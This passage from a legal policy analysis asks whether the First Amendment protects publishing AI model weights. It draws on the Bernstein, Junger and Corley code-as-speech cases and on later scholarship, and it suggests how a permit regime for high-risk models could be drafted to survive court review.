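In a 2002 case about permits for events in Chicago's parks, the Court held that a licensing system that applies regardless of content doesn't need all three, but officials must still follow clear standards that a court can review.

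Duffield's charge of prior restraint succeeds only if publishing weights is a form of expression. The approval of new medicines, for example, isn't considered a prior restraint because medicines aren't speech.

### Source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley. He wanted to publish the source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The State Department told him he needed a licence because its export rules classed encryption software as a munition. He sued, and a district judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech and that the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint.

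The government moved encryption under the Commerce Department's rules, and the lawsuit became *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Bernstein's victory by two votes to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to one another, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. It added that it was not declaring all software expressive.

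Because Snuffle was source code, the panel said it had no opinion on whether object code, the translated version that a computer runs, is speech. Mark and Scher write, incorrectly, that the court rejected the idea. The error matters here because weights arguably resemble object code more closely than source code. The full court later agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, the government relaxed its rules, and no final appellate ruling followed. A future court may find the panel's reasoning persuasive but doesn't have to follow it.

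The other academic was Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, who wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The Commerce Department allowed him to export a printed book chapter containing code but required a licence for the software itself. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. Unlike the Bernstein opinion, the Junger opinion remains in force. But the court also accepted that judges should consider what code does as well as what it expresses. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

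A third case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), shows how the government can win even if code is speech. A magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

### Whether weights express anything

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that these precedents don't extend to weights. He writes that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. A reader would learn nothing from a printout of Llama 3's weights. Mark and Scher, one of whom works at MIRI, agree that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They add that even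 if weights were speech, courts would probably allow a permit system with proper procedures.

Supporters of open release can compare weights to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Researchers with the right tools study weights to learn how a model represents facts, and they publish modified weights to share their findings. The comparison is reasonable for a laboratory's experimental model, but weaker for a commercial release that most people download to run.

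Another argument is based on the model's output. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, draws on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court indicated that social media companies exercise protected editorial judgement when they curate posts. A developer also chooses what its model will and won't write. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, argues that most current proposals to regulate AI restrict speech because of its content and would fail strict scrutiny. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) told NTIA that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication of open models. In early 2026, Cato and the free-speech group FIRE called Claude "fundamentally expressive" in a court brief reported by Reason (2026). That dispute concerned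 the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic remove safeguards, so a ruling for Anthropic would not necessarily settle anything about publishing weights.

Salib (2024), a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, argues that a model's outputs are not protected speech because they have no protected speaker. He thinks an AI's answer is no more its developer's speech than a child's words are the parents'. But he accepts that the First Amendment gives some protection to tools that help people speak, and a language model is plainly such a tool. On his view, a restriction on weights would probably still face some scrutiny, though less than a restriction on a newspaper.

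The choice between these views would largely determine the outcome.

| If a court treats weights as | What the government must show | Likely result for a publication permit |
|---|---|---|
| A product, not speech | A reasonable link to a legitimate purpose | Lawful |
| Speech that also does something, where the law targets what it does | An important purpose, and no much greater burden on speech than necessary | Depends on the evidence of danger and how narrow the tier is |
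| Speech restricted because of its content | A compelling purpose, and no less restrictive way to achieve it | Probably unlawful, except perhaps for the gravest dangers |

The test in the middle row seems the most likely to apply if a court finds any expression in weights, since it follows *Junger* and *Corley*. Under that test, the government could defend requiring a permit for a model in the draft's high-concern tier if testing shows that the model can help build a biological weapon. It would have more trouble defending the requirement for a model that is in the tier only because it is near the frontier, since it would be restricting expression without evidence of a particular danger.

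Nobody knows which row a court would choose. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, still called the question unclear in late October 2026. After the Fable 5 order, Dean W. Ball urged lawyers to look for good test cases and for plaintiffs from outside the laboratories (Mowshowitz, *The Once And Future Fable #5*).

### Writing a permit that could survive

Vagle advises building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime for weights, whether or not the weights turn out to be speech. The Center's draft would need considerable changes to follow this advice. It accepts that panels may miss their 60-day deadline. The applicant has to show that its system deserves a permit, whereas *Freedman* put the burden on the censor. Officials may consider an applicant's reputation, the sort of discretion that troubled the *Bernstein* panel. A court would also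 need clear and convincing evidence to set aside some stricter rules, a standard that protects the agency rather than the speaker, contrary to *Freedman*.

Most of these defects are easy to fix in drafting. Congress could replace reputation with specific requirements and make the agency prove to a judge, within a fixed time, that the weights are dangerous. It is harder to decide what happens if the agency misses that deadline. If the developer may then publish, a staff shortage could lead to an irreversible release, but if the developer must keep waiting, the delay itself becomes the restraint. A short automatic hold that only a judge could extend would limit both problems.

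Under Section 21 of the draft, if striking out an unconstitutional provision would leave the law ineffective, courts should amend it instead. The amended provision should reduce major security risks as far as the Constitution permits. The policy analyst Matt Mittelsteadt took this to mean that AI was too scary for the Constitution to apply. Mowshowitz disagrees, because the clause requires judges to stay within constitutional limits, and he thinks including one like it would be good practice for all laws. But he recognises that courts can't normally rewrite statutes. A judge might be willing to limit the weights permit to models with a proven dangerous capability, but would be less likely to invent the deadlines and standards of proof that the draft lacks.
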